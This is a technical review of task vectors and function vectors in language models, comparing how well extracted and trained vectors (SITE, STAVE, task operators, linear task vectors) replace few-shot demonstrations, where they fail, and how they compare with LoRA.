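Dong and colleagues prove more generally that if a rank-one matrix maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, then $y = x$ or $y = -x$. This is because $x$ and $y$ must be multiples of the same vector, and applying the matrix twice must return the original. The researchers associate $y = x$ with copying a word and $y = -x$ with antonyms, and predict that task vectors will fail on other two-way mappings.

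The test used LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations per prompt. The vectors in the first two results columns come from prompts that show only one direction.

| Task | Vector, forward only | Vector, reverse only | Few-shot, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| "go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
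| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Present and past | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
| Antonyms | | | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | | | 100% | 98% |

Switching case is the clearest failure. Demonstrations gave perfect accuracy, while the vector usually led to the right letter but didn't determine its case. The evidence from the other tasks is less clear because few-shot prompts also did much worse when the two directions were mixed, but the vector's performance dropped more. For English and French, its recovery was about 101% forward and 85% in reverse, but only 65% when the directions were mixed.

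Averages over 33 tasks in two larger models show the same weakness. They also allow a rough check of whether a task vector helps as much as one demonstration.

| Task group | Pythia-12B, one demonstration | Pythia-12B, vector | Pythia-12B, four demonstrations | LLaMA 13B, one demonstration | LLaMA 13B, vector | LLaMA 13B, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62% | 63% | 78% | 70% | 69% | 85% |
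| Letters and lists | 73% | 85% | 83% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| Translation | 43% | 62% | 72% | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| Grammar and antonyms | 57% | 83% | 89% | 56% | 85% | 89% |
| Two-way mappings | 42% | 42% | 58% | 45% | 51% | 67% |

In Pythia-12B, the vector scored 42% on two-way mappings and between 62% and 85% on the other groups. One ordinary demonstration did about as well as the vector on knowledge and on Pythia's two-way mappings, but clearly worse on letters, translation and grammar. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten demonstrations could well be more informative than any one of them. But the accuracy from one demonstration is a poor guide to the accuracy a user should expect from the vector.

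The rank-one argument also doesn't hold literally for a language model. A model that could only output multiples of one vector couldn't name a different capital for each country, but models given task vectors clearly can. Real models have nonlinear layers and stored knowledge, and the vector only has to select among their skills. The argument is more plausible in a weaker form, in which a single blended rule can't easily specify when to apply one mapping and when to apply its reverse.

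Another possible explanation is that the vector depends on the dummy query used to extract it. If that query is a lowercase letter, the hidden state may represent only "make it uppercase", so the vector would carry one direction even if the model had inferred both. Comparing vectors from lowercase and uppercase dummy queries would help to distinguish this explanation from blending.

Dong and colleagues also tried using more than one vector. They kept four demonstrations in the prompt and replaced the hidden state at every arrow with a separately extracted task vector. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy on two-way mappings was 67.2% with the demonstrations alone, 70.4% with one vector at the last arrow and 72.5% with vectors at all five arrows. The gain is small, and the prompt is as long as before.

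### Negation and tasks with several steps

Understanding negation requires identifying the negating word and the words it affects, called its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and its scope is "call customer service often". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested vectors for both tasks in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using sentences from online reviews. The tests included only the questions that each model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations.

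The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at the best layers when the task was to find the negating word. For scope, they reached between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, answer format and kind of vector. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope.

The high scores are less impressive than they look because always answering "not" would be right 64.7% of the time on the full test set. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J scored 62.0% and Qwen3-4B 64.3%, both below that baseline. A vector could do well on the filtered questions just by making "not" more likely in every sentence. Even a rank-one mapping could do this, since almost every query needs the same output.

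Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two reasons why the vectors fail on scope: the answers usually have several tokens, and the models may not learn scope well from demonstrations. Answer length is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the format asked only for the last word of the scope. But GPT-J scored only 24.5% in that format with demonstrations, while always giving the sentence's last word would have scored 56.9%. The model had barely learned the task, so there was little for a vector to capture.

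*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) provides better evidence that vectors can guide longer answers. The researchers built 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, and had large Qwen models write at least 30 input-output pairs for each. They extracted task vectors from six demonstrations in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3-8B. A language model graded the answers for format and correctness, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones.

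After a single injection at the arrow, Llama-3-8B translated a whole sentence into French, although it turned "the novel" into "this book". The vectors also worked for assigning a headline to one of four topics and for turning "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." They failed on tasks that combine several operations. When asked to categorize "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with the vector only repeated the items in different orders. With the few-shot prompt, it labeled the banana as a fruit, the pen as a writing instrument and the shark as an animal.

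Across the whole collection, the vectors scored higher for format than for correctness, as the results on multiple-choice benchmarks would suggest.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspect that a model represents a multi-step task in several hidden states, one for each step. To test this, they asked Llama-3-8B to turn descriptions of cars into records listing the color, city and model. As Llama wrote each record, they replaced the current token's hidden state with one from a token in the last demonstration's record, trying each token in turn.

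In the paper's example, the model wrote the car's color only when given the hidden state from the punctuation after "color". The state from the first of two commas in the record made the model write "city" next, and the state from the second made it write "model". The commas are identical as text, so their hidden states must also reflect their position in the record. A vector taken from the arrow before the record begins would have to contain all of these steps at once. One example is limited evidence, but it gives a plausible reason why task vectors do well on one-step rewriting and badly on labelling a list.

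### Vectors that perform a different task

A vector can also raise accuracy while making the model do something other than the intended task. *The imposters among us*, a LessWrong post, describes a case in Llama-3.2-3B. Each task was to move a month forward by a fixed number of months, so a shift of three turns March into June. Each of the 12 possible shifts had one function vector. Some vectors came from prompts with demonstrations about all the months, and others from prompts that used only a few.

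The vectors from September-to-December prompts passed the usual checks. The model could do the task when given the demonstrations, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.99, and injection raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. But in 95% of cases, the model named a month adjacent to the query month, whatever the intended shift. Most of the gain in accuracy apparently came from shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months, for which the right answer is the same month or a neighboring one.

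A simple score exposes the problem:

$$M = \frac{N_{\text{intended}} - N_{\text{neighbor}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

$N_{\text{intended}}$ is the number of answers that fit the intended shift, and $N_{\text{neighbor}}$ is the number that are neighboring months. The test leaves out shifts for which the two are hard to tell apart. The average $M$ was +0.35 for vectors from all 12 months and −0.94 for those from September to December. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength tested on the faulty vectors made $M$ positive.

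The likely cause is a lack of variety in the prompts. Those based on all 12 months contained 8.6 different input months on average, compared with 3.0 for those based on four months. With so few distinct inputs, a vector may mostly capture the more familiar idea of a neighboring month. The result comes from one model and one family of tasks, so it's unclear how common the problem is. But people with little labelled data are the most likely to repeat the same few examples, and they wouldn't be able to detect the problem from an average accuracy score.

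### New templates and new question formats

A vector extracted from one prompt format may not work in another. Todd and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 20 templates that varied the text and punctuation around the inputs and outputs. Without demonstrations, adding the function vectors gave an average accuracy of 40.0%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-J in the original template. Accuracy varied widely between templates. The vectors kept much of their effect when the layout changed, but a user couldn't count on them to work in any particular layout.

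Those templates all posed the same kind of open-ended question. *Causality ≠ Invariance* varied the format more, comparing open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. It covered seven tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and matching causes to effects, with 50 prompts for each combination of task and format. It tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

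In Llama 3.1 70B, the direction of a function vector depended much more on the prompt format than on the task. Vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same task were nearly orthogonal, whereas vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across different tasks. If a vector represented "antonym" in general, the antonym vectors from different formats should point in similar directions.

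The model's function vectors still grouped by format when it had to answer multiple-choice questions with the chosen word instead of its letter, so letter answers alone don't explain the grouping. The result also didn't depend on including heads that matter only for multiple choice. Three heads were among the ten most influential in every format, and their combined outputs were also nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

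Patching function-vector heads across prompt formats can still affect answers, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the direction. The best head patched from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the right answer's probability by 23 percentage points, while the best head in the reverse direction raised it by only two. Answering a multiple-choice question involves comparing the options and selecting one, and an open-ended prompt doesn't require the model to represent those steps.

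### Concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* also proposes an alternative called a concept vector. Like a function vector, it is a sum of attention-head outputs, but a different score determines which heads to include. For a head with output $a(p)$ on prompt $p$, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \rho\big(\cos(a(p), a(q)),\; s(p, q)\big)$$

over all pairs of prompts $p$ and $q$. Here $s(p, q)$ is 1 if the two prompts show the same task and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose there are four prompts, with antonyms and plurals each in an open-ended and a multiple-choice version. A head scores high if its outputs are similar for the two antonym prompts and for the two plural prompts. It scores low if its outputs are similar only when the format matches.

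Concept vectors grouped mainly by task, although they kept some trace of the prompt format. They also share few attention heads with function vectors. Even among the top 100 heads for each in Llama 3.1 70B, only six were the same.

The researchers wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one task followed by two of English-to-French translation to see what the two kinds of vector do. The models tended to continue with the translation, and the researchers intended the vector to push them back to the first task. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability when the researchers added antonym vectors from each format.

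| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 (beginnings of French words) | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors carried over the language and punctuation of their source prompts. Vectors from Spanish prompts also made the larger models more likely to answer in French, so they seem to contain a general foreign-language signal. Across all tasks, function vectors had the stronger effect when the source and test prompts had the same format, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed.

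Concept vectors are poor substitutes for demonstrations because they have almost no effect on a query given alone. In the ambiguous prompts, three demonstrations had already introduced the antonym task, and the concept vector only needed to strengthen it. The prompt "salty →" had no demonstrations, so there was no task to strengthen. For use across several prompt formats, it is therefore probably better to extract a separate function vector from each.

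### Checks for each symptom

These checks should use labelled questions that played no part in building the vector.

| Symptom | Check | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| The vector has no effect | Measure few-shot accuracy, then search over layer, strength and number of heads | If demonstrations fail too, the model can't do the task. If the search helps, the settings were wrong. |
| The vector needs hundreds of heads | Build another vector from the same number of random heads | If it works as well, the ranking of heads adds nothing. |
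| A two-way task stays near 50% | Score each direction separately | One high score and one low score mean that the vector holds a one-way rule. |
| Answers look right but are wrong | Score format and content separately, then test each step of the task alone | If the single steps work, the problem is combining them in one vector. |
| Accuracy is high but most answers are the same | Compare with always giving the most common answer | If the vector does no better, it may only favor that answer. |
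| Accuracy rises on some questions only | Count answers that fit a likely rival task, where the two tasks differ | More rival answers than intended ones mean that the vector performs the wrong task. |
| The vector fails in a new format | Extract a new vector from demonstrations in that format | If accuracy returns, the old vector was tied to its format. |

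## Training the vector or choosing its heads by gradient

The function vectors and task vectors of 2023 are computed entirely from few-shot prompts, and researchers used labelled answers only to choose the heads or the layer. Later methods also use labelled answers to fit the strength of the injection, its location or the vector itself, and several match or beat few-shot prompts. But the more a method learns from labelled answers, the closer it comes to ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy may then have little to do with the fact that demonstrations produce a usable vector.

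The table lists the main methods, ordered roughly by how much they fit to labelled answers. The last column is for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and hidden states of 4,096 entries.

| Method | What it takes from few-shot prompts | What it fits | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task operators | A scale and a shift for each head | Nothing | 0 |
| Linear task vector | Final hidden states | A map between hidden states, using unlabelled queries | 16.8 million |
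| I2CL | Average attention and feed-forward outputs | Injection strengths | About 130 |
| Multimodal task vectors | Average head outputs | Which heads to replace | 1,024 |
| SITE | Average head outputs | A mixing weight for each head | 1,024 |
| Learned task vector | Nothing | One vector | 4,096 |
| STAVE | No activations | Two vectors | 8,192 |
| LoRA, in one typical setup | Nothing | Added weight matrices | 3.4 million |

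### Rescaling each head's output

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of how demonstrations change one attention head. At the arrow in "Kenya →", the head divides its attention between the demonstrations and the rest of the prompt. Its output is therefore

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the rest of the prompt, $w$ is the share of attention on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what the head copies from the demonstrations. If the head puts 60% of its attention on the demonstrations, then $w = 0.4$, so $u'$ shrinks to 40% of its size before $b$ is added.

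To get a reusable task operator, the researchers run eight demonstrations with each of 32 unlabelled queries and average $w$ and $b$. On a query without demonstrations, they multiply each head's output by the average $w$ and add the average $b$. These averages are fixed for the task, but their effect varies with the query because $w$ multiplies the head's output for that query. Adding a function vector does not scale the original outputs.

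The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH500 contains harder ones. The model writes out its reasoning for both.

| Task | Zero-shot | Function vector | Task vector | Task operator | Eight-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
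| GSM8K | 37.9% | 41.7% | 41.3% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| MATH500 | 27.6% | 28.2% | 26.0% | 25.4% | 28.8% |

On tasks where demonstrations help a lot, the operator provides most of the same benefit, even when the older vectors fail. On MATH500, neither demonstrations nor the operator helps this model much.

It's less clear that dependence on the query explains the improvement. The older vectors act only at the end of the prompt, whereas the operator also acts on the query's own tokens and on every token the model generates. When Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the fixed template text in Qwen3-4B, accuracy at reversing sequences fell from 39% to 8%. Accuracy at removing duplicates fell from 17% to 9%, below the function vector's 16%. Translation accuracy stayed at 67%. Much of the operator's advantage on the harder tasks therefore comes from acting at more tokens.

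At the template tokens, the operator reached 67% on translation with both the scale and the shift, but 0% with either one alone. The shift alone also scored 0% at converting words to uppercase, while an ordinary function vector reached 95% on that task in the same model, so a smaller fixed vector can succeed where this shift fails. Adding a shift to every head in every layer, without shrinking anything, probably changes the hidden state too much.

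As the number of demonstrations grows, the heads give nearly all their attention to the demonstrations and $w$ approaches zero. Performance on two of the three tasks tested rose at first and then declined. Averaging operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations solved this problem. On the task of removing duplicates, the averaged operator beat the few-shot prompt with 64 demonstrations.

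### A linear map at the last layer

The linear task vector, which Kwon and colleagues propose, also depends on the query. It acts on the last token's hidden state after the final layer, just before the model converts that state into word probabilities. The researchers run 256 unlabelled queries twice, once alone and once after the same 30 or so demonstrations. They then look for a matrix $W$ that predicts the difference between the two final states:

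$$W^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_W \sum_{j=1}^{256} \left\| h_{\text{few}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zero}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zero}}(x_j) \right\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The last term penalizes large entries, which makes this a ridge regression. It has an exact solution, so no gradient descent is necessary. The only labels it uses are those in the demonstrations. For a new query, the method adds $W^* h_{\text{zero}}$ to the final state.

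This keeps very little of the 2023 mechanism, since there are no heads to find and no later layers to carry out the task. The model has finished processing the query, so the matrix can only extract information already in the final state.

On the eight classification datasets, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 75.5% with the linear task vector and 82.7% with demonstrations. The linear task vector provided 62% of the demonstrations' benefit, compared with 38% for the ordinary task vector. In the other four models, the linear task vector provided between 61% and 85% of the benefit.

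Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix with a fixed vector, the average difference between the two states. Accuracy fell to 55.7%, worse than with no vector. A small neural network in place of the matrix reached 77.7%, and a 16-layer network reached 79.4%. A map that depends on the query is clearly better at the last layer, because a fixed vector there raises or lowers the same labels for every query.

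The method does much worse on longer outputs. It raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) for English-to-French translation from 28.4 to 30.5, while demonstrations raised it to 35.7. On GSM8K, it reduced accuracy from 22% to 20%. A version fitted and applied at every output token reached 29%, compared with 50% for demonstrations.

### Transfer from a larger model

A small model can also use a map fitted to a larger model's few-shot predictions. The two models' hidden states have different lengths, so Kwon and colleagues compare logits, the scores a model gives each word before converting them into probabilities. They fit a matrix that predicts the difference between the large model's few-shot logits and the small model's zero-shot logits from the small model's zero-shot hidden state. Both models must use the same tokenizer so that their logits refer to the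 same vocabulary.

With predictions transferred from Qwen-2.5-72B, using about ten demonstrations per dataset, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 80.0%, up from 73.6% with its own linear task vector. But putting the same ten demonstrations in the 7B model's prompt gave 80.6%, and using 30 gave 84.7%. On average, the transfer replaced the small model's few-shot prompt without improving on it, and fitting the map required running a model ten times as large.

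The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. On the objective-or-subjective dataset Subj, the transferred map reached 90%, against 76% for the small model's few-shot prompt. On TREC's question types, the map reached 71%, against 87% for the prompt. The large model was much better than the small one on Subj and worse on TREC, so the small model seems to take on the large model's strengths and weaknesses. Transferring the map is close to distillation, in which researchers train a small model to imitate a large one, and it could be useful when the small model learns poorly from demonstrations.

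### Learned strengths and learned heads

In 2024, two methods began using labelled answers to adjust where or how strongly to inject vectors. As Park and colleagues describe it, I2CL averages the attention and feed-forward outputs from many one-shot prompts and adds these averages at every layer, with strengths learned from labelled queries. Multimodal task vectors, developed for models that accept images, replace the outputs of selected attention heads with averages from few-shot prompts. Reinforcement learning chooses the heads by trying different selections and favoring those that make the right answer more likely.

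Park and colleagues propose SITE, a three-step method that makes the choice of heads continuous so that ordinary gradient descent can optimize it.

1. Run 50 prompts, each with ten demonstrations, and average every head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $j$ in layer $\ell$ $t_{\ell j}$.
2. Give each head a mixing weight $\alpha_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. Run labelled queries without demonstrations, replace each head's output $o_{\ell j}$ with the mixture below, and adjust the weights for 400 steps to make the right answers more likely.
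3. For a new query, apply the same mixture once, at the last token of the prompt.

$$o_{\ell j} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_{\ell j})\, o_{\ell j} + \alpha_{\ell j}\, t_{\ell j}$$

Training changes only the weights, not the model or the averages. Like a task operator, the mixture scales a head's output and adds a vector to it. But SITE's weights end up near 0 or 1, so it mostly either replaces a head's output or leaves it unchanged. SITE also puts each average back into the head that produced it, so it doesn't add outputs from different layers at a single point.

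The table compares SITE with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt tuning, an older method, trains a few extra input vectors and places them before the prompt. The row with random vectors comes from a control experiment that helps explain SITE's success.

| Method | 57 short tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 9.9% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 16.4% |
| Ten-shot | 76.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% | 47.2% |
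| Multimodal task vectors | 73.2% | 34.7% | 34.1% | 42.5% |
| I2CL | 79.9% | 28.0% | 27.1% | 50.6% |
| Prompt tuning | 75.1% | 33.2% | 10.6% | 33.5% |
| SITE with random vectors | 82.9% | 40.8% | 34.4% | 50.5% |
| SITE | 90.0% | 47.3% | 38.8% | 58.0% |
| LoRA | 86.8% | 45.8% | 41.0% | 60.4% |

SITE did better than prompting with ten demonstrations on all four benchmarks. On the short tasks, it did so in all 12 models tested, by 10 to 14 percentage points on average. It scored 47.3% on ANLI, where always giving the same label would score about 33%.

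After training, about half of the heads had weights above 0.5. Replacing only those heads' outputs with their averages gave 88.9% on the short tasks, while replacing only the other heads' outputs gave 3.7%, lower than replacing none. Todd and colleagues had used about 2% of a model's heads. The larger share here doesn't necessarily mean that half the heads carry the task, because SITE has no penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant heads towards zero. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that a handful of heads is enough, and so is the finding that Mistral-7B needed hundreds of heads to name capitals.

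SITE also chooses heads separately for each task. In one task, the model has to pick the only verb from a list with four adjectives. Accuracy was 98.1% with the heads chosen for that task, but 1.0% with the same averages and the heads chosen for picking an adjective from among verbs. The heads for translating into French, German and Spanish were almost interchangeable. These results limit how far one set of heads can serve every task, which is an assumption behind the original function vectors.

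SITE's accuracy on the short tasks fell to 44% when it was restricted to the last third of the layers. It was 82% with only the first third and 85% with only the middle third. Other vectors also lose much of their effect at late layers.

### Training the vector itself

Yang and colleagues took nothing from demonstrations. They added a vector $\theta$ to one hidden state and trained its values by gradient descent to minimize

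$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is a query without demonstrations and $y$ is its correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such vector at the middle layer averaged 83.5% over seven datasets. Eight demonstrations gave just under 80%, and function vectors and task vectors less than 40%.

Training also makes the vector's location much less important. At the prompt's fourth token, where the extracted vectors had almost no effect, a trained vector reached 78.4% accuracy. Training a separate vector for each of the last five tokens raised accuracy to 86.4%. But placing vectors at the last five tokens in every fourth layer reduced it to 51.4%, probably because so many trained values overfit the simple word tasks.

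These vectors are useful for studying how an injected vector affects the answer. A head that attends to a token multiplies the token's hidden state by two fixed matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds the result to the last token's hidden state. A vector injected at the last token therefore passes through these matrices in every later head. Yang and colleagues calculated the combined result,

$$\sum_{\text{later heads}} W_O^\top W_V\, \theta$$

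rescaled it to the length of $\theta$, and injected it in place of $\theta$. This restored much of the gain in accuracy. A similar reconstruction using the feed-forward blocks restored far less, so the vector seems to work mainly through attention heads.

A minority of heads has most of the influence. The researchers estimated each later head's effect on the right answer and found that disabling the top 10% did much more damage than disabling a random 10%. Many of the top heads were just after the injection layer, with a second group near the end of the model. They attended more to the last few tokens than other heads did, which lets them read the injected vector.

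For movie-review sentiment, a single matrix describes most of what later layers do to the vector, and the researchers split that matrix into a rotation and a stretch. The rotation turns vectors from early layers towards the words "positive" and "negative". Vectors from late layers already point roughly that way, so the model mostly changes their length. This explains how trained vectors can work at late layers, at least on a task with only two answers.

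A vector trained on one task rarely helped with another. Yang and colleagues trained one on SNLI, an older and easier dataset related to ANLI, and tested it on six other datasets. It scored between 0% and 1.3% on five of them and 46.2% on RTE, a similar task with the same labels. RTE has two possible answers, so guessing would do about as well. The vector apparently made the model answer "true" or "false" without helping it choose correctly between them.

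These experiments support the 2023 claim that an injected vector depends on computation in later layers. However, gradient descent can settle on any vector that produces the right answers, and that vector may not act like the task representation the model itself forms from demonstrations.

### Two vectors at the input

STAVE, which Ding and colleagues published in October 2026, moves the trained vectors to the very beginning of the model. It adds them to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, so it has no heads or layers to search for. A readout vector $r$ goes to the last token and any other tokens that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". A context vector $c$ goes to most of the remaining tokens, including the question and any image:

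$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{r}{\sqrt{N_r}} \quad \text{or} \quad e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_c}}$$

$N_r$ and $N_c$ are the numbers of tokens in the two groups. Dividing by their square roots keeps the total size of the change the same in long and short prompts.

Both vectors start at zero. During training, the model receives each labelled query twice, once alone and once after one to eight demonstrations. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to make the right answer more likely in both cases. After training, users need only the query and the two vectors.

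Why two vectors? Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to token $t$'s embedding. If a set of tokens $S$ shares one vector and the change has total size $\rho$, the largest reduction in loss, to a first approximation, is

$$\Gamma(S) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}} \left\| \sum_{t \in S} g_t \right\|$$

With separate vectors for groups $A$ and $B$, the largest reduction in loss is $\sqrt{\Gamma(A)^2 + \Gamma(B)^2}$. Suppose the groups are equally large, the sum of $A$'s gradients is perpendicular to the sum of $B$'s, and $\Gamma(A) = 3$ and $\Gamma(B) = 4$. Two vectors can then reduce the loss by at most 5, and one shared vector by at most about 3.5.

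The gradients in real models were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.20 across 18 text tasks and five models. STAVE beat a single shared vector by an average of 44 points where the gradients agreed least and 28 points where they agreed most. In image prompts, the many image tokens also take up most of a shared update. In Idefics2-8B, the last token and answer cue accounted for 76% of the gradient before training but would have received less than 2% of a shared vector's update.

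STAVE averaged 91.5% on the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, compared with 90.8% for fifteen demonstrations and 91.0% for SITE, which Ding and colleagues ran on the same tasks.

For image tasks, they trained on 1,000 examples per dataset. VQAv2 and OK-VQA test question answering about pictures, and COCO tests captioning. The COCO scores measure similarity to human captions and can exceed 100.

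| Model and dataset | Zero-shot | Best few-shot (8, 16 or 32) | LoRA | STAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 27.7 | 68.6 | 74.7 | 76.1 |
| LLaVA, OK-VQA | 12.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 | 55.8 |
| LLaVA, COCO | 107.3 | 124.6 | 129.4 | 130.5 |
| Idefics2, VQAv2 | 47.6 | 67.6 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| Idefics2, OK-VQA | 29.5 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 61.0 |
| Idefics2, COCO | 80.5 | 129.5 | 132.8 | 134.2 |

These scores slightly favor the trained methods because each method's score is its best result across passes through the training data, measured on the same questions used for the final score. In separate tests with held-out questions, STAVE still had the best average on both models, ahead of I2CL and multimodal task vectors. It scored lower than a method with 272 times as many fitted numbers on four of the ten model-dataset combinations.

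The two vectors seem mostly to bring out answers the model already has. On VQAv2, the right answer's first token often ranked highest among the task's possible answers even without the vectors, but Idefics2 almost never produced it. The readout vector alone made the model answer in the right form. The context vector alone moved the right answer up the ranking more often but rarely changed the output, and the best results required both vectors.

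STAVE also shows that a fixed vector can match demonstrations on these tasks when it is trained on labelled answers and added early enough in the model. STAVE adds the same two vectors to every query, but the answers differ because every layer processes the vectors together with the query. Task operators and linear task vectors show that making the vector depend on the query can help when it isn't trained on labelled answers.

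### Extracted information or light fine-tuning?

SITE's patching results are weak evidence that it succeeds by finding where the model stores information about the task. Averages from the same demonstrations produced 88.9% accuracy in one half of the heads and 3.7% in the other. But gradient descent had selected the first half because replacing those heads' outputs helped, so a large gap was likely whatever the reason the replacements worked.

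In a more informative control, Park and colleagues replaced the averages with random vectors, which contain nothing from the demonstrations, and trained only the mixing weights. This version reached 82.9% on the short tasks, more than ten demonstrations did, and produced 91% of SITE's gain over the bare query. On the other three benchmarks, it produced 79% to 86% of the gain. The researchers suggest that it works like a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model's bias terms, the constants added at each layer. Increasing a head's mixing weight also removes some of its normal output, so training may help partly by turning heads off.

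The averages from demonstrations still add about 4 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark. They also don't require many prompts. SITE reached 89.7% on the short tasks with averages from a single ten-shot prompt instead of 50.

STAVE provides independent evidence that extracted activations aren't necessary, since it matched SITE on the 18 short tasks without using any. It also barely needed demonstrations in its training prompts. When Ding and colleagues trained it only on bare queries, instead of on prompts both with and without demonstrations, accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.5%. The drop was larger, from 92.2% to 88.9%, if the user later added a demonstration to the query.

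STAVE's closest predecessor is arguably prompt tuning, which dates from 2021, two years before function vectors. Both methods use labelled answers to train vectors at the model's input, but STAVE changes the existing tokens instead of inserting extra ones. It seems to improve on prompt tuning, the best of whose three versions reached 83.9% on the same text tasks, but the improvement doesn't depend on how models represent demonstrations.

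Most of the trained methods' accuracy therefore seems to come from fitting a few numbers to labelled answers. The 2023 finding accounts for more of the accuracy of task operators and the linear task vector, which learn about the task only from how demonstrations change the model's activations. These two usually remain somewhat below few-shot accuracy, as expected of methods that imitate the effect of demonstrations. SITE and STAVE can exceed few-shot accuracy because they learn from additional labels.

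### Extra labels and comparisons with LoRA

Because those extra labels make a comparison with a ten-shot prompt unfair, Park and colleagues also tried longer few-shot prompts on four tasks. With 100 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B matched SITE at sorting news stories and finding the names of organizations, but it remained well behind at choosing the middle or alphabetically last of five words. On those last two tasks, the model learned much more from gradient descent than from reading the examples.

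SITE may need few labels. Park and colleagues report that 30 to 50 labelled examples usually gave strong results, although their main experiments used more. STAVE lost only a few points on image tasks when Ding and colleagues cut the training data to a tenth, or 100 examples. That is still more than many people have when they write a few-shot prompt.

Someone with that many labels could also use LoRA. Published comparisons mostly favor the vectors, but the margin depends heavily on the setup.

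| Test | Trained vector | Its accuracy | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 short tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | SITE | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| ANLI, Llama-3.1-8B | SITE | 47.3% | 45.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | SITE | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | SITE | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| 18 short tasks, five older models | STAVE | 91.5% | 77.7% |
| Movie-review sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | Learned task vector | 92.9% | 91.6% |

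SITE and LoRA both averaged 58.5% across the four benchmarks. LoRA did better on the two that require expert knowledge or complex reasoning, where changing a model's weights may be more useful than redirecting its existing skills.

LoRA's settings may have hurt its results in some of these tests. Park and colleagues applied it only to the matrices that determine where heads attend, leaving what the heads copy unchanged, and used one learning rate for every task. In the sentiment test, Yang and colleagues limited it to a single matrix in the first layer so that it would have about as few trained parameters as their vector. On the 18 short tasks, LoRA did worse than five demonstrations even though it trained on up to 256 labelled queries, and its accuracy varied by several points between runs. These results seem to reflect poorly chosen settings more than a limit of fine-tuning, especially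 since LoRA came within three points of STAVE on every image task in the table.

Kwon and colleagues compared a linear task vector with LoRA using different numbers of demonstrations, although they trained LoRA to reproduce few-shot hidden states instead of labelled answers. The linear task vector was more accurate with ten demonstrations. LoRA was more accurate with 30 or 50, but took about three times as long to prepare.

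## Computing cost compared with few-shot prompts and cached prompts

Replacing demonstrations with a vector makes each query faster, but building the vector takes time. On text tasks, published running times imply that the time saved exceeds the building time after anywhere from a handful of queries to nearly 28,000. These comparisons seem to use few-shot prompts that the model processed in full for every query. When the demonstrations are fixed, prefix caching should avoid most of that repeated processing too, and it keeps few-shot accuracy.

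### Break-even against ordinary few-shot prompts

Suppose that building a vector takes time $E$, and that a query takes $t_{\text{few}}$ with demonstrations and $t_{\text{vec}}$ with the vector. The vector starts to save time overall after

$$N = \frac{E}{t_{\text{few}} - t_{\text{vec}}}$$

queries. If a query takes as long with the vector as with demonstrations, the vector never catches up.

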